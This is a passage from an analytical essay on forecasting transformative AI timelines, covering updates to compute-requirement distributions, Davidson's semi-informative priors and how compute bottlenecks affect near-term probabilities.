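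If the forecaster reserves some probability for human-level AI being unreachable, each failure raises the chance of success at the next OOM by less. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* represents a similar possibility, that a lost letter is not in the desk, by adding imaginary drawers that nobody can open. If the forecaster gives the unreachable case 10% and spreads the rest evenly over 20 OOMs, four failures raise the chance for the next OOM from 4.5% to only 5.5%, and the probability of the unreachable case also grows. With a prior over the chance of success per unit of effort, each failure can instead lower the chance for the next attempt.

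### How strong is the evidence?

Like the update to the unreachable mass, truncation assumes that developers would have produced TAI if their compute had been enough. AlphaStar's developers used 10^23 FLOP to train it to play a video game, which did not test what else 10^23 FLOP could do. In 2020 nobody had tried anything close to 10^27 FLOP, so for most of her range, Cotra's evidence was that companies had chosen not to attempt such large runs.

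Companies' choices are informative if they had thought seriously about the possible profit. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 1% of $100 trillion in a year is worth $1 billion. Nobody made such an investment, which might be because the chance was tiny or because few investors had considered it. The second explanation looks better in hindsight, because the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports since 2020 suggests that companies had been undervaluing large runs. Cotra doesn't think markets are always efficient either. Her cut was therefore probably too confident at the time, though developers have since tried much of the range and not produced TAI.

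Developers have also trained many models at GPT-4 scale. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the site could do that many every month. In 2023, a run of that size was close to the frontier, and the evidence against a requirement of 10^25 FLOP came from very few attempts. Developers can now test many designs at that scale, so continued failure to produce human-level AI is much stronger evidence against that requirement.

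A failed run in 2020 gives some evidence about what 2020 algorithms could do with that much compute, but a later algorithm might succeed with less. Cotra points out that distributions for later years may therefore put some probability below 10^23 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP in 2020 would become about 10^20 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. A forecaster using 2026 as the base year should therefore discard the old limit and set a new one from recent runs.

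Some new methods improve AI with little change in training compute. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of AI's recent progress to models that do more computation on each problem after training. It puts GPT-5's training compute less than one OOM above GPT-4's, whereas earlier GPT models each used about two OOMs more than the last. On this account, GPT-4's failure to transform the economy was weak evidence about what a training run of similar size could achieve two years later. A commenter replied that the gain was worth about two years of progress but would not continue for long, because the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people. Even if the commenter is right, a forecaster in 2023 who assumed that GPT-4 showed everything its training compute could achieve would have been overconfident.

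TAI's effects would also lag behind its training. If a transformative model took two years to change the economy, the absence of those effects in 2026 would be evidence only about models trained by 2024. In the even-spread example, moving the hard cut back from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the probability of each remaining OOM from 6.25% to 5.6%, the same as with the straight-line cut. The lag matters less if forecasters can recognise a transformative model from its abilities before it has much effect.

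These complications make it hard to rule out a whole anchor. Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's short-horizon anchor ruled out, because existing AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and is progressing through those that take hours. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, and a model trained with quick feedback may learn to do much longer tasks. The compute evidence doesn't rule out the anchor either. Suppose efficiency has tripled every year, so that runs of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 count as 7 × 10^29 in 2020 terms, and a forecaster gives no probability to requirements below that level. In the bell-curve version of Cotra's mixture, about 65% of the short-horizon anchor's probability remains. Its weight falls from 20% to 15%, while the lifetime anchor's weight falls from 5% to less than 2%.

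### What if the evidence removes high requirements?

Kokotajlo's thought experiment about a trillion times more compute affects the other end of the distribution, where requirements are high. Someone who finds it convincing might cut the probability that R is above 10^35 FLOP, 12 OOMs above AlphaStar, from 50% to 20%. The 30 percentage points removed have to go to lower requirements. Kokotajlo divided them in proportion to the existing probabilities, which also raised the chance that a few more OOMs would be enough. He defended this step against two critics in the comments on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*.

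One objection was that a plan for building something with a trillion dollars is no reason to think a million dollars would do. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you think a local bridge will need between 10^2 and 10^9 tons of steel, and then learn that the world's longest bridge took 450,000 tons. You should rule out higher amounts and spread their probability over all the remaining ones, rather than putting it all just below 450,000 tons. You should therefore also become more confident that the bridge will need only a few hundred tons. If your probability was spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the probability of each remaining one would rise from 14% to 27%.

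The other critic, Joe Collman, objected that this depends on where the original probabilities came from. He gave an example with two fair coins:

| First coin | Second coin | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 25% |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 25% |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 25% |
| Tails | Tails | 3 | 25% |

Before you see either coin, the chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and all of its probability moves to a score of 2. The chances of scoring 1 and 2 are then 50% each, because the second coin carries no information about the first. Renormalising the original chances of 1 and 2 would wrongly give 67% and 33%.

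Kokotajlo replied that this is still elimination followed by renormalisation. Seeing heads on the second coin also eliminates the second row of the table, which is half the ways to score 1. The two remaining rows are equally likely. He was right about the arithmetic, but his reply also supports Collman's main point, since anyone who tracked only the scores would have got the wrong answer.

Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* shows that renormalising the probabilities of the surviving possibilities is correct exactly when the observation was equally likely under each of them. Their example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, so the chance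 that he would open door 3 was perhaps one half. Door 2 is then twice as likely as door 1, although renormalising makes them equal. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the mistake to using a list of possibilities too simple to include how the information was selected.

Selection matters for Kokotajlo's essay too. He acknowledged that his decision to write about 12 OOMs instead of six was some evidence that six would not be enough, although he said he had other reasons for choosing 12.

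Kokotajlo suggested a model with two unknowns to show how the coins might resemble AI. If researchers soon have important new ideas, fewer than seven more OOMs are needed. If they don't but current methods scale, seven to 12 are needed, and if neither happens, more than 12 are. If new ideas have a 20% chance, scaling has a 60% chance, and the two are independent, the three ranges have probabilities of 20%, 48% and 32%. Learning that current methods scale rules out the last range but leaves the first at 20%, whereas renormalising the two remaining ranges would raise it to 29%.

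Collman held a similar view. Most of his probability for very low requirements came from the possibility that some unforeseen combination of techniques would work surprisingly well. Kokotajlo's examples used enormous compute in fairly straightforward ways, so they provided little evidence about such surprises.

Kokotajlo thought scaling might succeed after only one OOM, below the range of seven to 12. He argued that most of the reasons for thinking 12 OOMs would be enough apply almost as well to 11 or ten. Accepting those reasons should therefore lower the probability of requirements just below 12 OOMs, and the lowest requirements should gain more than a proportional share.

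The choice of update considerably changes near-term forecasts. In the next table, the prior gives 20% to requirements within six OOMs, 30% to the next six and 50% to anything higher. Each update cuts that 50% to 20%. For Kokotajlo's argument, the middle range is also assumed to lose a fifth of its probability before renormalisation.

| How the forecaster redistributes the probability | Up to 6 OOMs | 7 to 12 OOMs | More than 12 OOMs |
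|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| All of it to the middle range, as with the coins | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| In proportion | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Extra to the lowest range, as Kokotajlo argued | 36% | 44% | 20% |

Kokotajlo had another argument that doesn't depend on the update. A person who gives 80% to 12 OOMs or fewer, but only 20% to six or fewer, puts 60% between six and 12. Kokotajlo thought this was overconfident, because it makes 11 OOMs far more likely than 13 when nobody knows enough to justify such a steep curve. He suggested at least 50% by nine OOMs and about 25% by six. The first critic thought a steep drop could be reasonable, since a failure with 12 more OOMs would suggest a fundamental problem that a thirteenth was unlikely to solve.

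Kokotajlo conceded that people know something about how the evidence bears on each requirement, so they can't assume that it affects all of them equally. Collman conceded that low requirements should gain some probability, and placed the right answer somewhere between no change and proportional renormalising. Kokotajlo still thought the lowest requirements should gain the most. Collman's range seems a sensible default for someone with specific reasons for their low-end probabilities, but proportional renormalising is easier to defend for someone who started with an even spread and has no such reasons.

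The same condition applies when failed runs remove low requirements. If the forecaster learns only that 10^27 FLOP was not enough, renormalising is correct, because that failure was certain under every higher requirement. But forecasters also see what the failed models can do. Systems that prove famous theorems and write most of a company's code seem more likely at 10^27 FLOP if TAI needs 10^29 FLOP than if it needs 10^41. If, in the even-spread example, these abilities were 10% less likely for each additional OOM between the frontier and the requirement, the next OOM would get 12% of the probability instead of 6.25%.

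Nobody has measured that 10%, and the answer depends on how difficulty is distributed among the remaining tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which describes how the AI Futures Model uses coding uplift, treats this distribution as a separate assumption. Even after matching the model to today's uplift, the forecaster has to choose whether AI will become able to do the remaining coding tasks at almost the same time, or whether there is a long tail of tasks it can't do until much later. If there is a long tail, impressive abilities today are weaker evidence that the requirement is near.

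## Can ignorance be expressed as a chance of success per unit of effort?

A forecaster needs a distribution over the compute requirement before updating on the absence of human-level AI. In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson tries to assume less. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI does not exist yet. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He treats each unit of effort as a trial that might have produced AGI, each with the same unknown chance of success.

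### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability p of rising on any given day, and treated all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

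Every year of work on AGI so far has failed, so after N failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). There were 64 failed years from the start of the field to the end of 2020, which gives 1/66 for 2021. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson finds two severe problems with this calculation. Using the rule in 1956, the founders of the field would have assigned 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% to AGI within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. The even spread over p expresses a strong opinion that AGI is easy rather than ignorance, and 64 failures don't fully correct it.

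### The generalised rule

Davidson replaces the even spread with a beta distribution, a family of curves over p with two parameters, α and β. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

α/(α + β + n).

Here α and β are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures that the forecaster counts before the real trials begin. Laplace's rule sets both to one.

Before any trials, the formula gives α/(α + β), which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n/α). The forecaster therefore chooses N to set the starting chance and α to set how quickly failures reduce it. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/1,100 if α is 0.1, to 1/200 if α is 1, and to 1/110 if α is 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/1,100 much too large and the drop to 1/110 much too small. He prefers α between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses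 1.

With α = 1, the chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is

m/(β + n + m),

and half of the initial probability falls within the first β trials. The number of trials needed then follows what statisticians call a beta-geometric distribution.

The length of a trial stops mattering if the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of AGI within the first 20 years. There are more monthly trials than yearly ones in that period, but each has a smaller chance of success, which offsets the larger number.

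### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson uses outside information here, which is why he calls the result a "semi-informative" prior. He looks for groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI and uses each group to estimate a chance of success per year.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 |
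| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which few can succeed in any decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The rate at which mathematicians resolved them | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least, and the 11 technologies all succeeded, a selection effect he tries to allow for in the conservative estimate. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

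With one trial a year and α = 1, the first-trial probability has these effects:

| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

Someone who starts with a 1/300 chance of success per year learns little from 64 years of failure, because they didn't expect success in that time. Davidson concludes that the failure so far can't justify a very low forecast. A forecast of 1% or 2% by 2036 has to come from the belief, held before the research started, that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failure does rule out very high forecasts, since even an extremely optimistic starting point gives no more than about 20% by 2036.

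### Counting compute instead of years

Some years contain far more research than others, which makes a calendar year an odd unit of effort, so Davidson also counts trials in compute. Each 1% increase in the largest training run so far is one trial, and a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. He uses percentages because equal absolute increases would put almost all the probability in one or two orders of magnitude, as he explains in a note to the version that Coefficient Giving first published.

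One of his ways to set the first-trial probability borrows Cotra's figure for evolution:

1. Start counting at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a model with the brain's computing power for about two weeks. Davidson assumes that developers would need at least this much to debug an AGI.
2. Assume a 50% chance of success by 10^41 FLOP. That is 20 OOMs higher, or about 4,630 trials, so β is 4,630 and the first-trial probability is 1/4,631.
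3. Count the failures. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, which is 2.5 OOMs above the start, or 570 failed trials. The chance on the next trial falls to about 1/5,200.
4. Project the supply. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and each dollar buys 100 times as much compute as in 2020, there will be another 3.3 OOMs, or 760 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 760/(4,630 + 570 + 760), or 13%.

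If the largest run instead costs $100 billion, the supply grows by 6.3 OOMs and the chance is 22%.

Another version assumes a 50% chance of success by 10^24 FLOP, the compute in a human upbringing, and starts counting from the compute one dollar could buy in 1956. It gives only 9% and 16% for the same two budgets, even though its assumption sounds more optimistic. On that assumption AGI had nearly a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence lowers the forecast more than in the evolution version, which starts counting so late that it includes hardly any failures.

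### The 8% estimate

Davidson's third type of trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years. He estimates that this total grows by 11% a year in AI, compared with about 4% for American research as a whole, so AI gets roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field.

| Type of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
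| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All the figures are for AGI by 2036. The "late start" counts failures only from about 2000, when a computer with the brain's estimated speed first cost less than $1 billion, or from a similar threshold in compute.

He combines the three types in a mixture, giving each an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, then updates the weights on the fact that AGI has not yet been developed. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical choices throughout lower the 2036 probability to 1%, and more optimistic ones raise it to 18%.

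The first-trial probability affects the answer most and has the weakest evidence behind it. The type of trial has the next largest effect. Defining trials by compute instead of years nearly quadruples the central estimate, because Davidson expected compute to grow quickly and because half the weight in his compute estimate is on models with a late start. The starting date matters a lot only to someone who began with a high first-trial probability, since the early failures barely change anyone else's estimate. Halving α from 1 to 0.5 lowers the central calendar-year estimate only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

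The chance of success is highest on the first trial, when researchers have built nothing yet, which is an obvious weakness. Davidson tests this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements. If he keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%, because probability moves from the early years to later ones. The increase depends on not knowing how many achievements are left. Under Laplace's rule, someone sure that three independent achievements were still missing in 2020 would get 0.8% for 2036 instead of 20%.

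The idea of a "first trial" at AGI may also seem meaningless, because research isn't a series of yearly random draws. Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic. He argues that a forecaster can ignore them and treat the beta-geometric curve as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI will take. This seems right, but it removes the original reason for choosing that curve. Davidson then has to argue that other reasonable curves would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, and he admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

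### Falling and rising chances

In Davidson's framework, each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial, whereas with a log-uniform distribution, each failure raises the chance of success in the next order of magnitude. The table compares the evolution version of his compute model with a log-uniform distribution he also considers. Both start at 10^21 FLOP, and the log-uniform distribution puts 80% of its probability below 10^41 FLOP and 20% above.

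| OOMs tried without success | Chance for the next OOM, evolution version | Chance for the next OOM, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 7% |
| 15 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 17% |

Davidson's forecaster believes that AGI has some fixed difficulty, with no known upper limit on the effort required, so a long run of failures is evidence that the difficulty is high. After ten failed OOMs, this forecaster's median for the additional compute needed has grown from 20 OOMs to 30. The other forecaster believes that the answer probably lies within a known range, so each failure rules out part of that range. After the same ten failed OOMs, the second forecaster's median is only 7.5 more OOMs.

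The choice therefore depends on whether evolution's compute is a believable upper limit. Davidson recommends the log-uniform distribution to anyone who thinks it is, because his own framework handles upper limits badly. Suppose AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10^40. If each OOM is a trial and α is 1, the beta-geometric curve has to put more than half of its probability on the first three OOMs to leave only 10% above 10^40. Cotra gives a 90% probability that evolution's compute would be enough, so her view fits the log-uniform shape much better. Someone who accepts Lin's doubts about that limit has more reason to use Davidson's framework.

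In 2021, the two shapes produced similar probabilities for 2036. The log-uniform model gave 15% with the $100 million budget and 29% with the $100 billion budget, while the other gave 13% and 22%.

### How the estimate looks in 2026

*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (Epoch AI, 2022), a visual guide to the framework, agrees that failure so far is weak evidence against AGI in the near term, and suggests that the method could be useful for other forecasts. It also stresses that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference classes. It reads Davidson's curve as giving a 10% probability of AGI by about 2044 and a probability that stays below 50% this century.

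Most forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. Most of the current estimates in Astral Codex Ten's review fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In METR's simple model from 2026, AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032, though that is a narrower milestone than AGI. A forecaster whose median for AGI is in the mid-2030s gives it a probability of about 50% by 2036, six times Davidson's figure.

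The gap has widened over time. Davidson calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if there were still no AGI by 2025, assuming that research inputs grew as he expected. Compute has grown much faster than his lower projection. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 3.5 OOMs above GPT-3, so developers have already covered the 3.3 OOMs that the $100 million budget allowed for 2036. If compute grows at half its recent rate for another ten years, it will gain 3.5 more OOMs. For AGI by 2036, the evolution version then gives 3.5/(20 + 6 + 3.5), or 12%, the log-uniform model gives 18%, and the calendar-year version gives less than 3%.

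So faster growth in compute explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from evidence about what AI systems can do, which Davidson deliberately left out. In 2021 he thought this evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Current forecasters mostly treat such evidence as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, so the newer forecasts don't show that it was a bad one, only that a forecast for 2036 now depends little on it.

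## Does wide uncertainty imply a high chance of human-level AI soon?

A forecaster who can't say within 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) how much compute human-level AI needs might seem unable to say anything about the next five years. But developers are crossing those orders of magnitude quickly. If the forecaster has spread probability over all of them, some of it lies in the part that developers will cross soon. Over short periods,

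chance per year ≈ chance per OOM × OOMs crossed per year.

Paul Christiano used this reasoning in 2022, when he defended Cotra's report in an online discussion. He thought it was easy to arrive at a broad distribution with about 5% on each OOM, which he converted to a couple of percent a year. That conversion implies that effective compute was growing by about 0.4 OOMs, or 2.5-fold, a year. Cotra's range of horizon lengths spreads her network anchors over much the same range of compute as the span from a human lifetime to evolution, so both approaches give a similar probability.

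### The conversion with two growth rates

| Growth in effective compute | OOMs per year | Chance per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 2.8% | 14% |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | 5.1% | 26% |

Both growth rates come from Astral Codex Ten. The lower one is what Cotra and Davidson expected, with effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. The higher one comes from Epoch AI data that John Crox used in a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model. In that data, physical compute alone grows 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.

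The five-year figures are sums of the yearly ones, because each 5% is a share of the original probability. Compounding a constant yearly chance would give slightly lower figures, 13% and 23%.

These figures apply when 20 OOMs remain. If the even spread runs from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and efficiency has tripled every year since, the largest runs of 2026 have reached the equivalent of about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Only 13 OOMs are left, and each now has 7.6% of the probability. Five more years at the faster rate would give a 39% chance of human-level AI, or 34% if the forecaster had originally assigned 10% to the possibility that no amount of compute would work.

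### When does more uncertainty mean a higher chance?

A wider range puts less probability on each order of magnitude (OOM), so width alone can't make TAI likely soon. Its effect depends on the forecaster's central estimate. The table shows the chance that five more OOMs will be enough, assuming a bell curve over OOMs with everything below the largest current run removed. At the faster growth rate, five OOMs would take about five years.

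| Standard deviation (OOMs) | Centre ten OOMs above current runs | Centre three OOMs above current runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 3 | 5% | 70% |
| 5 | 14% | 53% |
| 10 | 18% | 32% |
| 20 | 13% | 18% |

More uncertainty raises the chance of human-level AI soon for someone who thinks the compute requirement is far away, at least until the probability distribution becomes extremely wide, but lowers it for someone who thinks the requirement is close. In 2020, the argument from uncertainty was mostly an answer to people who felt sure that transformative AI was far off. Many forecasters now expect it within a few years, and for them the same uncertainty is a reason to be less confident.

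The argument also works only if the range begins near the current frontier. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to think that nothing below 10^33 FLOP would work, and spreads the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from there to 10^43. Starting from 7 × 10^29 FLOP, compute growing at the slower rate would not reach 10^33 within five years, so the chance of human-level AI in that time would be zero. At the faster rate, compute would reach 10^33 in about three years, and the chance would be 20% by the end of the fifth.

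Not knowing how much compute is needed doesn't justify this lower limit. A range starts at the frontier because smaller amounts of compute have failed, which is no reason to think that slightly larger amounts will succeed. Someone who knew no physics could spread probability evenly between the energy of today's largest rocket and the output of the Sun, and conclude that a rocket ten times as powerful had a fair chance of taking people to another star. Assigning 5% to the next OOM needs separate support.

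For AI, some of that support comes from estimates of how much computation a human brain does in a lifetime. In another online discussion, a participant estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps roughly that amount, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can therefore afford many experiments at that scale, as well as much larger runs. Partly for this reason, the participant gave human-level AI about a 20% chance within a decade even if progress in language models stalled. A sceptic replied that evolution had far more data than one lifetime provides, so the requirement might be closer to evolution's total. The participant agreed that both possibilities deserve some weight. The lifetime comparison justifies a nearby lower limit better than ignorance does, but it relies on the comparison with the brain that an even spread was supposed to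 avoid.

### Kokotajlo's argument against a sharp peak

Kokotajlo argued that steep distributions are overconfident, and that a forecaster therefore can't easily avoid giving the next few OOMs a substantial probability. He drew the most charitable distribution he could for someone who doubts that TAI is near, with 20% within six OOMs of AlphaStar and 60% on the next six, and still considered it overconfident.

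The distribution averages 3.3% probability per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute over the first six OOMs and 10% over the next six. Even this distribution gave about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030, depending on how fast compute and algorithms improved. He himself thought the first six OOMs should have about as much probability as the next six.

The online commentator adamShimi, a critic who defended a steep drop in probability after 12 OOMs, admitted that his reasoning felt odd and might be completely wrong. His reasoning also explains only why the probability should be low above 12 OOMs. A forecaster needs a separate reason to keep the probability low below 6 OOMs.

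Joe Collman's reply gives an invented example. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that approach X is viable, in which case five OOMs would be enough, and almost no chance that five would be enough otherwise. The forecaster also starts with a 30% chance that 13 OOMs or more are needed. New evidence then shows that approach Y has a 95% chance of being viable and would need at most 12. The chance that more than 12 are needed falls to 5% or less, but the evidence doesn't affect approach X, so the chance that five are enough stays at about 20%. That leaves at least 75% on the seven OOMs in between, an average of nearly 11% each.

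This peak is even sharper than the one Kokotajlo called overconfident, yet the forecaster reached it by sound reasoning, so a peak is not in itself a mistake. Kokotajlo's argument works best against people who have a general feeling that TAI is not close but no specific idea of what would have to happen for a small increase in compute to produce it.

He suggested a minimum of 25% by six OOMs and 50% by nine. This raises the average probability per OOM over the first six only from 3.3% to 4.2%, and still leaves 10% on each of the last three. So the argument changes near-term forecasts much less if forecasters accept only this minimum than if they adopt his own, flatter distribution.

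If efficiency has tripled every year, the largest runs in 2026 are nearly seven OOMs above AlphaStar in 2020 terms, and the first six OOMs have gone by without TAI. Someone who originally put 40% on each half of the range should now give the next OOM about 12%. Someone with the peaked distribution should give it about 14%, even though the peak originally made TAI look unlikely in the near term.

### Soon or slower

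The chance per year also depends on growth in compute and the research workforce, which can't last. The 80,000 Hours article *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) argues that both will hit bottlenecks around 2028 to 2032. If AI can't contribute substantially to AI research by then, the chance that it will become able to in any given year falls considerably.

Chip production is the main constraint. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. After one more doubling, they would use all of it, and supply could grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories, which need machines from a single company, ASML. Even if ASML made as many machines as it could, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, the compute available for AI would grow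 by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments and companies can't keep multiplying their staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. The next table applies the conversion at 5% per order of magnitude.

| Growth | OOMs per year | Chance per year |
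|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| Compute grows by 50%, efficiency still threefold | 0.65 | 3.3% |
| Both slow in the same proportion | 0.33 | 1.6% |

With an even spread, each failure raises the chance of success at the next OOM, but not by enough to make up for the slowdown in compute growth. Suppose 20 OOMs remain and growth continues at the fastest rate for four years. Developers cross 4.1 OOMs, with a 21% chance of success. If they fail, each remaining OOM has a 6.3% chance of success, or 2.1% a year at the slowest growth rate. Crossing another 4.1 OOMs at that rate would take more than 12 years.

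The slowdown might come later. 80,000 Hours points out that revenue from frontier AI is around $100 billion a year and has been more than tripling annually. TSMC spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment over the last five years, so an industry that earned trillions could pay for much more capacity. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could also pay two or three times the usual price for it.

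Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute researchers use for experiments. Both horizons and compute grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with their assumptions, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

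As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same algorithms throughout. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a similar slope in both families. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top. Treating human researchers as a separate input changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45%.

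If compute growth slows after about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast arrival of AI that completes one-month tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

Those dates already look late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, and it has doubled about every four months since 2024. 80,000 Hours extrapolates the newer trend to month-long tasks at 80% reliability in 2028, when the slowdown would barely have started. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. If they can, progress could accelerate just as chip supplies become tight.

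### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Some evidence from November 2026 points to faster growth, at least for now. A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that tracking this loss is key to understanding AI's progress. It gives OpenAI's record of the loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code.

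*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Putting this sevenfold increase straight into the conversion would be a mistake. If the old rate was equivalent to one OOM of effective compute a year, and each OOM lowered the loss by the same amount, the new rate would be equivalent to more than seven OOMs a year. At 5% per OOM, the chance of TAI would be over 35% a year. Scaling laws would make the figure higher still, because each OOM normally reduces the loss by less than the one before.

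The acceleration may be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had plenty of room to train larger models. On this account, the slow period before 2026 and the fast one after it belong to the same trend.

Nine months at the new rate would lower the loss as much as five years at the old rate, so two years of delayed progress at the old rate can't explain the whole fall. But if pretraining had stalled, the old rate was unusually low. A longer record should resolve this, because a one-off recovery would soon fade.

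Loss is also only a partial measure of what AI can do. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. For now, the OpenAI figures are a reason to give more weight to fast growth over the next year or two, but little reason to change the forecast for the 2030s.

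### Looking at the systems themselves

Christiano thought the most plausible criticism of his broad distribution was that people can tell from looking at AI systems that they are not far from transformative effects. He thought the second most plausible, especially against near-term probabilities of 20% or more, was that people can tell the systems are probably not that close.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, developers may not need any more orders of magnitude of pretraining compute to reach that milestone, and the chance of reaching it per order of magnitude hardly matters.

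On the other side, 80,000 Hours notes that AI systems remain unreliable. As of September 2026, the best models completed coding and AI research tasks of more than 16 hours about half the time, but could complete only two- or three-hour tasks 80% of the time. They do worse on messy work with no clear measure of success, which includes much professional work.

Even moderate evidence of this kind can outweigh the argument from uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster starts with the 26% chance of TAI within five years. If the evidence they see is three times as likely when TAI is that close as when it is not, the chance rises to 51%. If it is a third as likely, the chance falls to about 10%. The broad distribution is most useful to people who don't trust their own interpretation of current systems, or who find that equally informed people interpret them in opposite ways.

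### A broad distribution over dates

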